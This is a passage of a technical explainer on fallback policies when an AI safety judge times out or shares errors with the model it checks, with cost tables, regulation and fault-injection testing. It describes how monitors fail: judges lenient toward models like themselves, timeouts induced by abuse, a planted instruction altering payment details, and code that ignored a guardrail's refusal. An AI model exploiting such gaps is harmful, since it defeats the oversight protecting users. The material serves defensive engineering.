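For a product that writes a million drafts a day, 44 hours a year means about 1.8 million unjudged drafts, and 9 hours about 365,000. A product that fails closed also gives users more answers with a single provider, because it has no answer for about 53 hours a year instead of 87.

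Like the 10%, the 80% is a guess. Models at the same provider can fail at different times, as Claude Sonnet 5 and several other Claude models did in September. If β were only 40%, the hard state would last 26 hours.

The argument for separate providers is that they may make the judge more accurate. A judge from the same company as the drafting model may have learned the same blind spots, and would then approve the drafts that most needed blocking. These errors can happen whenever the judge is running, whereas shared hosting helps only during outages, so a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of sharing.

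Suppose 0.1% of a product's drafts are harmful, or about 365,000 a year. Suppose also that the product fails open and that its judge, which runs at a separate provider, misses 5% of harmful drafts. Moving the judge to the model's provider prevents 35 hours of unjudged drafts a year, which would have included about 1,450 harmful ones. If the new judge misses 5.4% of harmful drafts, it lets through about 1,450 more a year than the old one, which cancels the benefit. If it misses 6%, the move makes the product less safe.

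For a product that fails closed, shared hosting instead saves 35 hours of withheld answers, and any extra misses are the price.

A team can also get part of both benefits by running models from two different companies on one cloud service. Amazon's Bedrock, which GOV.UK Chat uses, offers models from several developers. The judge would still have a different developer from the model it checks, and a failure of the host would usually stop both together, leaving few unjudged drafts. However, the product would depend heavily on one host, and a fault that affects only one company's model would still leave the other running alone.

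A backup provider can undo the advantage of shared hosting. Suppose the model and the judge both run at provider A, and the team adds provider B as a backup for drafts only. When A goes down, the backup model at B starts writing drafts, but the judge is still unreachable. The product used to produce no drafts during such an outage, and now it produces nearly 42,000 unjudged drafts an hour. The product should switch the model and the judge together, or keep the backup model off until a judge is available.

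### Separate programs, similar mistakes

β describes components that stop at the same time. Two models can also run perfectly well and be wrong about the same draft. Outages are easy to see, but a shared mistake looks like agreement between two checks. Redundancy against outages doesn't necessarily protect against such mistakes, and a team has to measure the two separately.

Some software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. They assumed that the versions would fail independently. In the classic test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch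 an interceptor against a missile.

Each of the students' 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

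The students hadn't simply copied one another, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed by then involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, handled only one of the two angles at which they do. Both errors are easy to make, and the programmers made them while working separately.

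Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covers one small program and concludes only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Safety judges, though, make mistakes often enough for a team to measure how much those mistakes overlap.

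### How often language models err alike

Language models seem likely to share mistakes because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

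| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A team that chooses the best model from each of two providers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

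Some of the agreement must come from tempting wrong answers that also fool people. Passing a harmful draft because it looks harmless is the same kind of mistake, so a product team still has reason to worry about shared failures.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, corrected for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the real figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the measure is 0.5. The paper's own version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

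The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge from the drafting model's family may be similarly lenient about a draft's safety, though the experiment tested knowledge, not safety rules.

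For panels of judges, researchers often convert the correlation into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independence would predict fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%).

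Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. People disagreed on many pairs, so a few of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report a similar pattern in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge, and switching to each vendor's more expensive model didn't remove them.

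By contrast, one recent result suggests that different models can make largely different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked agents' work against a list of requirements. On average, the errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about code, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

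Those percentages are hard to compare with a correlation. If the overlap is the share of cases that both judges got wrong, out of those that at least one got wrong, two independent judges would have an overlap of about 5% if each is wrong 10% of the time, and about 18% if each is wrong 30% of the time. An overlap of 16% could mean strong dependence or none, depending on how often the judges were wrong. The study shows that judges with similar overall scores can fail in different ways, so the choice of pair matters.

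### What a second judge is worth

Correlation matters most when two judges read every draft and either can block it. Suppose each judge misses a fraction p = 5% of harmful drafts, and the product writes 1,000 harmful drafts a day. The fraction of those drafts that both judges miss is p² + φp(1 − p), where φ is the correlation between their misses.

| Setup | Harmful drafts released a day |
|---|---|
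| One judge | 50 |
| Two judges, correlation 0.39 | 21 |
| Two judges, correlation 0.21 | 12 |
| Two independent judges | 2 or 3 |

The correlation plays the same role here as β does for outages. A second judge still cuts the number by more than half, but the reduction is much smaller than the independence formula predicts, and the team pays for twice as many judge calls and gets more false alarms. The correlations come from tests unrelated to safety, so a team shouldn't copy them into its own estimate.

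The team can measure how much its own judges' errors overlap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this directly, because a judge built on a different model helps only if its errors differ from those of the model it checks. With 1,000 harmful drafts labeled by people, two independent judges would both miss two or three, while judges with a correlation of 0.39 would both miss about 21, a gap large enough to see in a single test. Drafts written by the product's own model are the most useful, because they include the kinds of harm that model tends to produce.

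A backup judge that works only during outages replaces the first judge, so each draft still gets one reading, and it makes little difference whether the two judges have the same weaknesses. The backup needs to catch harmful drafts on its own, with a threshold calibrated for it, and it needs to be available during the first judge's outages.

### Mapping what the providers share

The first step in designing a fallback is to find out what its parts have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that makes several components fail from it. A power failure is a root cause, and a shared building is a coupling factor. A product team can't prevent power failures at its providers, but it can avoid some of the coupling, especially in its own systems.

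| Layer | How two providers can share it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Both rent space in the same data center or cloud region | Supplier lists, contracts, direct questions |
| Network | Both use the same DNS or traffic service | Public network records |
| Login | The product keeps both access keys in one store | The product's own configuration |
| Billing | One cloud account pays for both | Invoices and account limits |
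| Gateway | One program forwards calls to both | The product's own design |

People often overlook the last three rows because these failures can happen while every provider is working. If a payment card expires and the cloud company suspends the account, the model and its backup both become unavailable. Rausand and Lundteigen also list shared staff and shared procedures as coupling factors. An engineer who replaces the access keys for both providers on the same afternoon, using the same faulty script, can lock the product out of both.

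A team should count the downtime of a known shared part separately and keep β for causes it hasn't identified. Suppose all calls go through one gateway that is down 0.1% of the time. That adds nearly 9 hours a year with no provider, about twice the 4.6 hours from the two-provider example. Running a second copy of the gateway might then help more than adding a third provider.

The map takes little more than staff time to make, but it has gaps because providers disclose few of their suppliers and can move work between data centers without telling customers. After months of reporting on Anthropic's lease in Memphis, outsiders still could not tell whether a fault there had affected Claude.

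### A second route to the same model

Several companies sell access to the same models. For example, a product can reach Claude through Anthropic or Amazon's Bedrock, and OpenAI's models through OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure. If the judge's usual provider fails, the product can send the same prompt to the same model through another provider.

The main advantage is that the judge applies the rules in nearly the same way, so the old threshold should still be roughly right. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of how products switch between providers, describes gateways that resend a failed call to another provider with the same contents. According to the study, these gateways largely solve the problem of getting a well-formed response when a provider fails. A well-formed response isn't enough for a judge, because a different model needs its own threshold.

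The routes have to be separate in practice. Bedrock can redirect calls to another of Amazon's regions, which helps if one region fails, but it would not help with a fault like the one at Google Cloud in June 2025, which spread to every region within seconds. If two companies sell the same model, a bad update to it could reach both. The second host's content filter could also reject the judge's prompt.

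The second route costs money even when nothing is wrong. The team needs another contract, a security review, and enough reserved capacity for about 700 judge calls a minute. If it waits until an outage to request that capacity, it will be competing with many other customers.

Suppose each route is down 0.5% of the time and β, the share of outages that hit both routes, is 30%, which seems a reasonable guess for two sellers of the same model. Adding the second route then cuts the time with no full judge from 44 hours a year to 13.

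### A local check and a last response

A small classifier on the product's own servers can cover part of those 13 hours. If it is down 0.5% of the time for unrelated reasons, all the checks will be down at the same time for about four minutes a year.

The four-minute figure overstates the benefit, because most drafts that a small classifier passes still count as unjudged. The classifier may also share mistakes with the main judge because it learned from similar data. Its servers have to handle about 12 drafts a second on average, and more at busy times, which is expensive for something the product uses 13 hours a year. The team can get more use from them by running the classifier on every draft, which also provides a second opinion.

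Ordinary code is a better local check for some rules. A program can refuse any payment above a fixed limit, or any email to an address outside the company, without calling a model. Its mistakes are unlikely to resemble a language model's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that tests, source checks and policy checks cover different obligations, so code that fully enforces a payment limit still doesn't check whether the accompanying message reveals private data. An agent could still carry out an action during an outage if code can check every rule that applies to that action.

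The fallback chain has to end in a step that needs no provider, such as a stored fixed message. Sending this message costs almost nothing but leaves the user without an answer.

The product can't try each step in turn for every user. With 3 seconds left for checking, a failed call to the judge and another by the second route could use up all the time before the local check starts. A circuit breaker on each route avoids this by making the product skip a route that keeps failing.

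### What financial regulators ask

Financial regulators ask firms more about shared suppliers than most regulators do. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Before signing a contract for a technology service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier or closely connected ones. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including using different suppliers, and consider the risks of long subcontracting chains.

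The question about subcontractors is the most useful for an AI product, because a bank may buy its model from one company and its judge from another, then discover that both run in the same cloud region. DORA also requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to have exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. A dependency map would supply much of what the bank needs for the register and the exit plans.

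DORA doesn't require a bank to have two AI providers, and its strictest duties depend on whether the product supports a critical function. An AI judge that clears payments probably does, while a chatbot that gives branch opening hours probably doesn't.

European supervisors can also directly oversee a technology supplier that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so supervisors could more easily examine the computers that run many models than the companies that make the models.

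The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, can recommend measures but can't make law. In November 2024 it named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the financial system. It separately warned that firms using similar models and data could make similar decisions. These two risks correspond to correlated outages and correlated mistakes. In October 2025 the Board followed up with indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI adoption, including how concentrated the suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked good data.

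Authorities need data from many firms because one firm's register doesn't include the other firms' plans. If 50 banks share a main provider and all name the same company as their backup, each bank's plan may be sensible on its own, but an outage at the main provider would send all 50 to that company within minutes.

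## Writing the policy in advance and testing it

Once a team knows which failures to expect, it has to choose a response for each. An engineer who chooses during an outage, with complaints coming in, will probably pick whatever gets the product answering again. Choosing well is easier before an outage, and much of the work is comparing a few estimated downsides.

### When to abstain

Let q be the chance that a draft with no verdict is harmful, H the average cost of a harmful draft that reaches a user, and B the cost of withholding a good one. Returning the draft has an expected cost of qH. Abstaining has an expected cost of (1 − q)B, because withholding a draft only does damage if the draft was good. The product should therefore abstain when

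qH > (1 − q)B

which is the same as H/B > (1 − q)/q. If q is 0.5%, abstaining is better once H is more than 199 times B. If q is 0.1%, H has to be more than 999 times B. (The earlier example gave 200 and 1,000 because it also charged for withholding harmful drafts.)

Teams can easily set H too low by picturing a typical mistake. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful payments lose £100 each and the other loses £1 million. The average loss is about £10,100, about a hundred times the typical loss. B is usually easier to estimate. If a customer who gets no answer phones the bank instead, B might be £5 of staff time.

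### Comparing all four responses

Now suppose B is 1, H is 1,000 and q is 0.5%. Returning the draft costs 5 and abstaining costs about 1. The other two responses need some assumptions:

- Escalating costs 2. Half of this is staff time and the user's wait. The other half is harm from drafts that reviewers wrongly clear, if they miss one harmful draft in five.
- Serving a degraded response costs 0.5. Of this, 0.4 is lost quality, since a list of links is less useful than an answer, and 0.1 is residual harm, if one degraded response in 10,000 is harmful.

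The ranking changes with H.

| H | Return the draft | Abstain | Escalate | Serve degraded | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Return |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | Degrade |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | Degrade |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 11 | 1.4 | Abstain |

Under these assumptions, returning the draft has the lowest expected loss until H reaches about 82, and a degraded response has the lowest from there to about 5,950. Above that, the degraded response's mistakes, though rare, cause a greater expected loss than giving no answer.

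Escalation never ranks first in the table because staff time alone counts as much as a withheld answer. It does better when withholding an answer causes a larger loss. If a payment is due tonight, that loss (B) might be 50. The loss is then about 50 for abstaining, about 20 for a degraded response that still loses 40% of the answer's value, and 5 for returning the draft. For escalating, it is still 2, or 3.5 if reviewers miss half of the harmful drafts. Escalation only works for as many drafts as the reviewers can read.

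### When q is unknown

Most teams won't know q when they write the policy. It is often higher than the overall share of harmful drafts, because harmful drafts may be more likely to make the check fail. But the team doesn't need an exact figure for every decision. It can calculate the value of q at which the best response changes, then ask whether the real value could be on the other side of that threshold.

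With H at 1,000 and B at 1, abstaining is better than returning the draft once q exceeds about 0.1%. If nobody on the team believes q could be that low, the team can rule out returning the draft. If their estimates fall on both sides of 0.1%, they need data on q.

The safest way to measure q is to withhold the drafts at first, save them, and run the judge on them once it works again, with a person reading the ones it flags. If the recheck finds no harmful drafts among 3,000, q is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming that the recheck catches nearly all harmful drafts and that later drafts are similar.

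A team should estimate q separately for timeouts and outages. During a complete outage, q is close to the general rate, unless attackers notice and send more harmful requests.

### A policy for a bank's assistant

Published advice mostly sorts failures by severity. Bhavsar, in *Production Guardrails for AI*, a guide from the guardrail vendor Galileo, recommends failing closed for safety checks and failing open for tone and formatting checks. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for overseeing AI systems, blocks high-risk actions and opens an audit case when its safety check runs late. It may let lower-risk actions through, but only with logging and escalation, and repeated timeouts move the system into a degraded mode. The prototype only demonstrated the design, so there is no evidence yet that these rules reduce harm.

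An on-call engineer needs a more specific policy, such as this one for an invented bank whose assistant answers general questions, gives personal advice and makes payments. In this example, B is £5. If there is time, the program retries the judge once and tries a second route to the same model before applying the table.

| Output | Single timeout | Judge outage | Outage of several providers |
|---|---|---|---|
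| General information | Return the draft and recheck it within 15 minutes | Show links to the bank's help pages | Show links stored on the bank's own servers, with a phone number |
| Personal advice | Withhold it, and deliver it later if the judge clears it | Withhold it, and offer a call with an adviser if the customer has a deadline today | Show a fixed message with a phone number |
| Payment action | Cancel it and open the ordinary payment form | Do the same, and send urgent cases to staff | Direct customers to the payment form or phone line, and cancel all pending actions |

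**General information.** Suppose a wrong answer about which documents a customer needs costs £250 on average if the bank corrects it within minutes. H is then 50 times B. At a q of 0.5%, returning the draft costs 0.25 and showing links costs about 0.4, so returning the draft is better. Showing links is better if q is above 0.8%. The bank should therefore start by showing links, and return drafts only after its rechecks put q safely below 0.8%.

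During a judge outage, the bank can't recheck or correct anything for hours, so suppose H rises to 500. Even if q falls to 0.1%, returning the draft has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.45 for links. The two are close enough for another bank to choose differently. If several providers are down, there may be no draft. If a backup model can still write drafts but no judge can check them, the bank treats the situation as a judge outage.

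Someone could also abuse the "return" cell by writing long questions to make the judge time out, so the bank allows only one unchecked answer per customer per day and 100 an hour in total. Once either limit is reached, customers get links instead.

**Personal advice.** A customer who locks up savings on bad advice can lose a lot of money, so suppose H is £50,000, or 10,000 times B. The earlier table puts returning the draft at 50 and abstaining at 1. After a single timeout, the customer usually loses only a few minutes, because the judge can check the saved draft soon afterwards. A day-long outage is more serious for someone whose mortgage offer expires that evening, so the bank offers a call. The adviser answers the customer's question without seeing the unchecked draft.

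**Payment actions.** With H at £10,000, returning the draft costs 10, abstaining costs 1, and showing the ordinary payment form costs about 0.6. The form is a good degraded response because it worked before the bank had an assistant, and the bank's usual fraud checks still apply to it. The assistant must not fill in the form from the draft, because a planted instruction could have changed the account number and the customer might approve the payment without noticing.

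In an outage, some customers with a payment due that day will be unable to use the form. Staff call them back on the number in the bank's records, and the request lapses if nobody handles it within 30 minutes. When several providers have been down, the assistant cancels pending payments because the customer may have already paid by phone.

The program chooses the row based on what the assistant did. The payment row applies if the assistant proposed a payment, and the advice row applies if it read the customer's account. The payment row also applies to anything the program can't classify. A question such as "Your security team asked me to move my savings, is that normal?" looks like general information but could involve a serious fraud, so a list of words such as "scam" and "transfer" can move questions to a stricter row, but never to a looser one.

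For the columns, the bank declares a judge outage when 20% of judge calls in a two-minute period return no verdict, and declares it over after ten minutes of normal service. These numbers are guesses that the bank should revise after its first tests.

### Changing the policy during an incident

Someone will want to change the policy during a long outage. Bhavsar's guide claims, without giving data, that support teams start overriding guardrails reflexively once more than 2% of blocked requests are false alarms. An outage that withholds thousands of good answers would create much stronger pressure to override them.

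At the hypothetical bank, the engineer on call may act alone to make any cell stricter, for example by switching general information from drafts to links. Loosening a cell requires both the engineer and the manager responsible for losses in that row. The manager needs a named deputy, since outages also happen at night. Nobody may loosen the payment row during an incident, because a mistaken payment can't be undone and customers can still use the form.

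Each exception lasts at most four hours. The program stores an end time with the exception and checks it before every use, so the written policy resumes even if everyone forgets to end the exception. To renew it, the same two people must decide again, after looking at how many unchecked answers have gone out. If the program can't read the exception, it applies the written policy.

Four hours is a compromise. A shorter limit would interrupt engineers who are trying to repair the fault, while a limit of several days could leave the check off long after the judge had recovered. The bank also records who approved each exception and why. If managers approve the same exception during three separate outages, they probably disagree with the written policy and should change it through the normal process.

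Bhavsar recommends policies that a team can change within seconds without reinstalling the software. This helps in an emergency, but a mistake can spread just as quickly, as Google's faulty quota policy did. The bank's program should reject any policy with missing fields and test each new policy on 1% of requests for a few minutes before applying it to all of them.

### Making the code follow the policy

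The first step is to give "no verdict" its own value, separate from "allow" and "block". This only helps if the code that displays answers or carries out actions uses that value. Weng and colleagues tested Skyvern, an open-source browser agent whose policy engine refused a harmful click in every run. The code that performs clicks never read the decision, and the attack succeeded in four of five runs.

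Weng and colleagues rank protections by what it takes to break them. An instruction in a prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or an attacker overrides it. A check in code fails only if the code has a bug. The strongest protection removes the ability altogether, for example by never giving the model a tool it shouldn't use. Only 25% of the constraints that needed this strongest protection had it.

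The bank can get close to the strongest kind by making its display function require a release record instead of plain text. The record contains the verdict, the time, the policy version and a fingerprint of the draft (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). The safety check creates this record when it returns "allow". One other component can create records for unchecked answers, but only where the policy permits them. If a programmer forgets to call the check, there is no record to pass to the display function, and it won't accept the answer without one.

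The fingerprint stops the program from releasing a draft that was edited after the check, because the edited draft no longer matches it. It also stops the program from using a late "allow" for one customer's draft to release another's.

Every screen has to use the same function. In GPT Researcher, a research agent, an earlier fix cleaned untrusted text in two of the places that display it but missed a third. Similarly, the bank's app might be protected while its email notifications quote the unchecked draft. The payment system itself should require the release record before making a payment.

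Some evidence suggests that repairs in code work. Weng and colleagues patched 38 flaws they had triggered, and the original attack then failed every time. The patches completely closed 23 of the flaws. Some of the others needed judgments about meaning that a simple rule can't make, so code can enforce the rule about missing verdicts, but the system still needs the judge for those decisions.

The program should also check its configuration before it accepts customers. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes an AI controller for a simulated chemical plant that raises an error at startup if a credential is missing or a model's name is unknown. If a call fails later, the controller stops the loop and marks the cycle as failed, without retrying or switching models. The bank wouldn't want to stop after one timeout, but the startup check would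 catch a misspelled judge name before it disabled anything.

In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, a typo in a server's name would have silently dropped an automatic check and could have turned a failure into a pass. None of the 76 checks had the typo, but the researchers added code that stops the program if one does. The bank could similarly list the checks each output needs and prevent its system from starting if any is missing.

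### Counting and rechecking unchecked answers

The bank needs separate daily totals for allows, blocks and missing verdicts, and a record of why each verdict was missing and what the customer received. It should calculate the block rate only from drafts that got a verdict, so that an outage doesn't distort it. Bhavsar points out that a sudden drop in the share of requests a guardrail flags can be as worrying as a rise, because the guardrail may have failed.

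The number of model-written answers that customers saw also has to match the number accounted for in the check's log. Suppose customers saw 198,600 of these answers in a day, and the log contains 197,900 allow verdicts for them and 500 unchecked answers that the policy permitted. That leaves 200 answers unexplained, so some part of the product is probably skipping the check. Error counts would miss this problem because a check that never runs produces no error. The number of displayed answers has to come from the display system's own log, since the check's log would miss the same 200.

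The threshold for an alert should depend on the possible harm. A single payment without a release record should trigger an alert that wakes someone up. For general information, the bank could raise an alert when it reaches half its hourly limit of 100.

When the judge recovers, the program rechecks the saved drafts, starting with those that customers have seen. If the judge flags an answer, a person must confirm that it was harmful before the bank contacts the customer. Drafts that the judge again fails to assess also go to a person, because leaving them out would make the estimate of q too low.

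The bank can use the results to check whether the policy still makes sense. If it rechecks 3,000 unchecked general answers and finds 15 harmful ones, it would estimate q at 0.5%, with a 95% upper limit just below the 0.8% at which showing links becomes the better choice. At 500 answers a day, collecting that sample takes six days. Returning those 500 answers has an expected cost of £625 a day, compared with about £1,010 for showing links. If q rose to 1%, returning the answers would cost £1,250 a day, and the bank should switch to showing links.

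The bank should also recheck the drafts it withheld. If the judge later clears 99.9% of them, the bank knows how many useful answers its policy blocked. It should delete the saved drafts after a fixed period, since they may contain account details.

### Testing with deliberate faults

Engineers test such rules by fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose and observing the result. Doing this in a live system is called chaos engineering. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, randomly shuts down servers to check that the system replaces them. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites research attributing up to 92% of critical failures to bad error handling. That figure is for ordinary software, but a safety check also depends on error-handling code.

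The bank can replace its judge with a small program that returns whatever the tester chooses. Each test uses one draft known to be harmful and one known to be harmless.

| What the fake judge does | What the program should record | Bug the test can find |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "allow" after the time limit | No verdict, late | The late reply releases another draft |
| Returns an empty reply | No verdict, unreadable | The code approves anything except "block" |
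| Returns "I can't help with that" | No verdict, refused | The program records a block or an allow |
| Drops the connection | No verdict, network error | A library catches the error and reports a pass |
| Returns Azure's `content_filter` error | Block | The program fails open on every error |
| Stops for ten minutes, then recovers | No verdict until it recovers | Retries keep the judge overloaded |

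The tester checks both the log and what the customer sees. The first five tests run in seconds, so the bank can repeat them whenever it changes its code, a library or a model. An upgrade that changes a default, as API7's did, would then fail a test before it reached customers.

Researchers have published several lists of faults for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses seven types, with timeouts making up 30% of the injected faults, malformed replies 3% and empty replies 2%. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues based their mix of faults on problem reports in 1,774 open-source projects that connect models to tools. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of that mix, and delays and missing replies only 9.7%.

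The two lists differ partly because people are more likely to report a recurring fault than one that disappears. A team should use its own logs to estimate how often each fault happens, but it should test every fault, including the rare ones. Empty replies may be rare, but an attacker who learns to cause them could get every draft through.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) also tested such faults, using a program placed between an agent and its tools to delay, corrupt or drop replies. They gave 25 tasks to agents built on two OpenAI open-weight models and three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them.

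Between 88% and 97% of runs still ended normally under faults, depending on the model and framework, but the answers were much worse. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its score than the one with 20 billion. That share varied more between frameworks, which suggests that error handling matters more than model size, though the researchers treat this as tentative. The mix of faults was also harsh, since 91% were of a kind that persists until someone repairs them.

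The high completion rate is the most useful finding for the bank because it means an agent can produce a normal-looking answer after a fault. A test that only checks for a reply would miss the fault.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, study a problem closer to that of a failed safety check. They ran five applications and injected ten types of fault, including one that forced a guardrail to pass a request it should have blocked. They then removed the markers that identified the injected faults, gave each run's log to five language models, and asked them what had gone wrong.

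| Fault | Logs in which the right fault was among a model's top three guesses |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 23 to 25 of 25 |
| The guardrail recorded a false pass | 0 or 1 of 25 |

The models usually reported no fault when the guardrail had recorded a false pass. Showing them the log of a run without the fault didn't help. A false pass looks exactly like a real one to anyone who doesn't know that the request broke the rules. This strongly supports recording a failed check as an error, because hardly any evidence of the failure remains once the program has written "pass". The test covered only five tasks per application, and a purpose-built detector might do somewhat better.

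Neither experiment timed out a safety judge and counted how many harmful drafts reached users, so a team has to measure that for its own product. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a tool that changes the replies from a model's API and could be adapted for this test. The program in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can also inject faults into model calls. It keeps matching logs of runs with and without the fault, but engineers have to compare them themselves.

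*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults on a repeatable schedule to compare systems under matching conditions. A bank that does this can replay a failed test after fixing the code.

Tests with a fake judge don't show whether the fallback can handle every customer at once. To test that, the bank should first simulate full traffic on the help pages. It could then turn off the real judge for ten minutes on a quiet morning, with payments already switched to the ordinary form. The drill should also include letting a test exception expire and calling the manager's deputy, because an out-of-date phone number can delay a decision as much as a software fault.

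### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness may be achieved through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. This is nearly the opposite of the "fail-safe" default in Mend's and OpenAI's libraries, which lets the request continue.

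The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it so that it halts "in a safe state". The system's provider must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. These measures must match the system's risk and autonomy.

Article 14 is much more specific about some uses of remote biometric identification. The organization using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the reviewers are away, the organization has to wait. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

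These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

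The bank's assistant may not be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists four high-risk uses for essential services, and answering questions about cards and making payments are not among them. One of the four is evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The Commission's guidelines, as the law firm William Fry summarizes them, class a system that evaluates creditworthiness as high-risk whatever else it does. If the bank let its assistant assess whether a customer could afford a loan, the whole assistant would probably be high-risk. Keeping the loan assessment in a separate system might avoid that, but the bank would need legal advice.

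Even for a high-risk system, Articles 14 and 15 leave most of the policy to the company. They don't specify whether to fail open or closed when a safety check returns no verdict, how long to wait for one, or who may change the rule during an outage. Robustness measures "may include" backup plans, so a second provider is not compulsory. The duty to be resilient could justify either keeping a service running or stopping it, although Recital 75 favors stopping when continuing would be unsafe.

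The articles also don't define a safe state for each product. If the assistant has moved money out of a customer's savings but hasn't yet paid the bill, stopping could leave the bill unpaid, while continuing would mean making an unchecked payment. The bank has to decide in advance whether the assistant should return the money to savings or leave it where it is and tell the customer.
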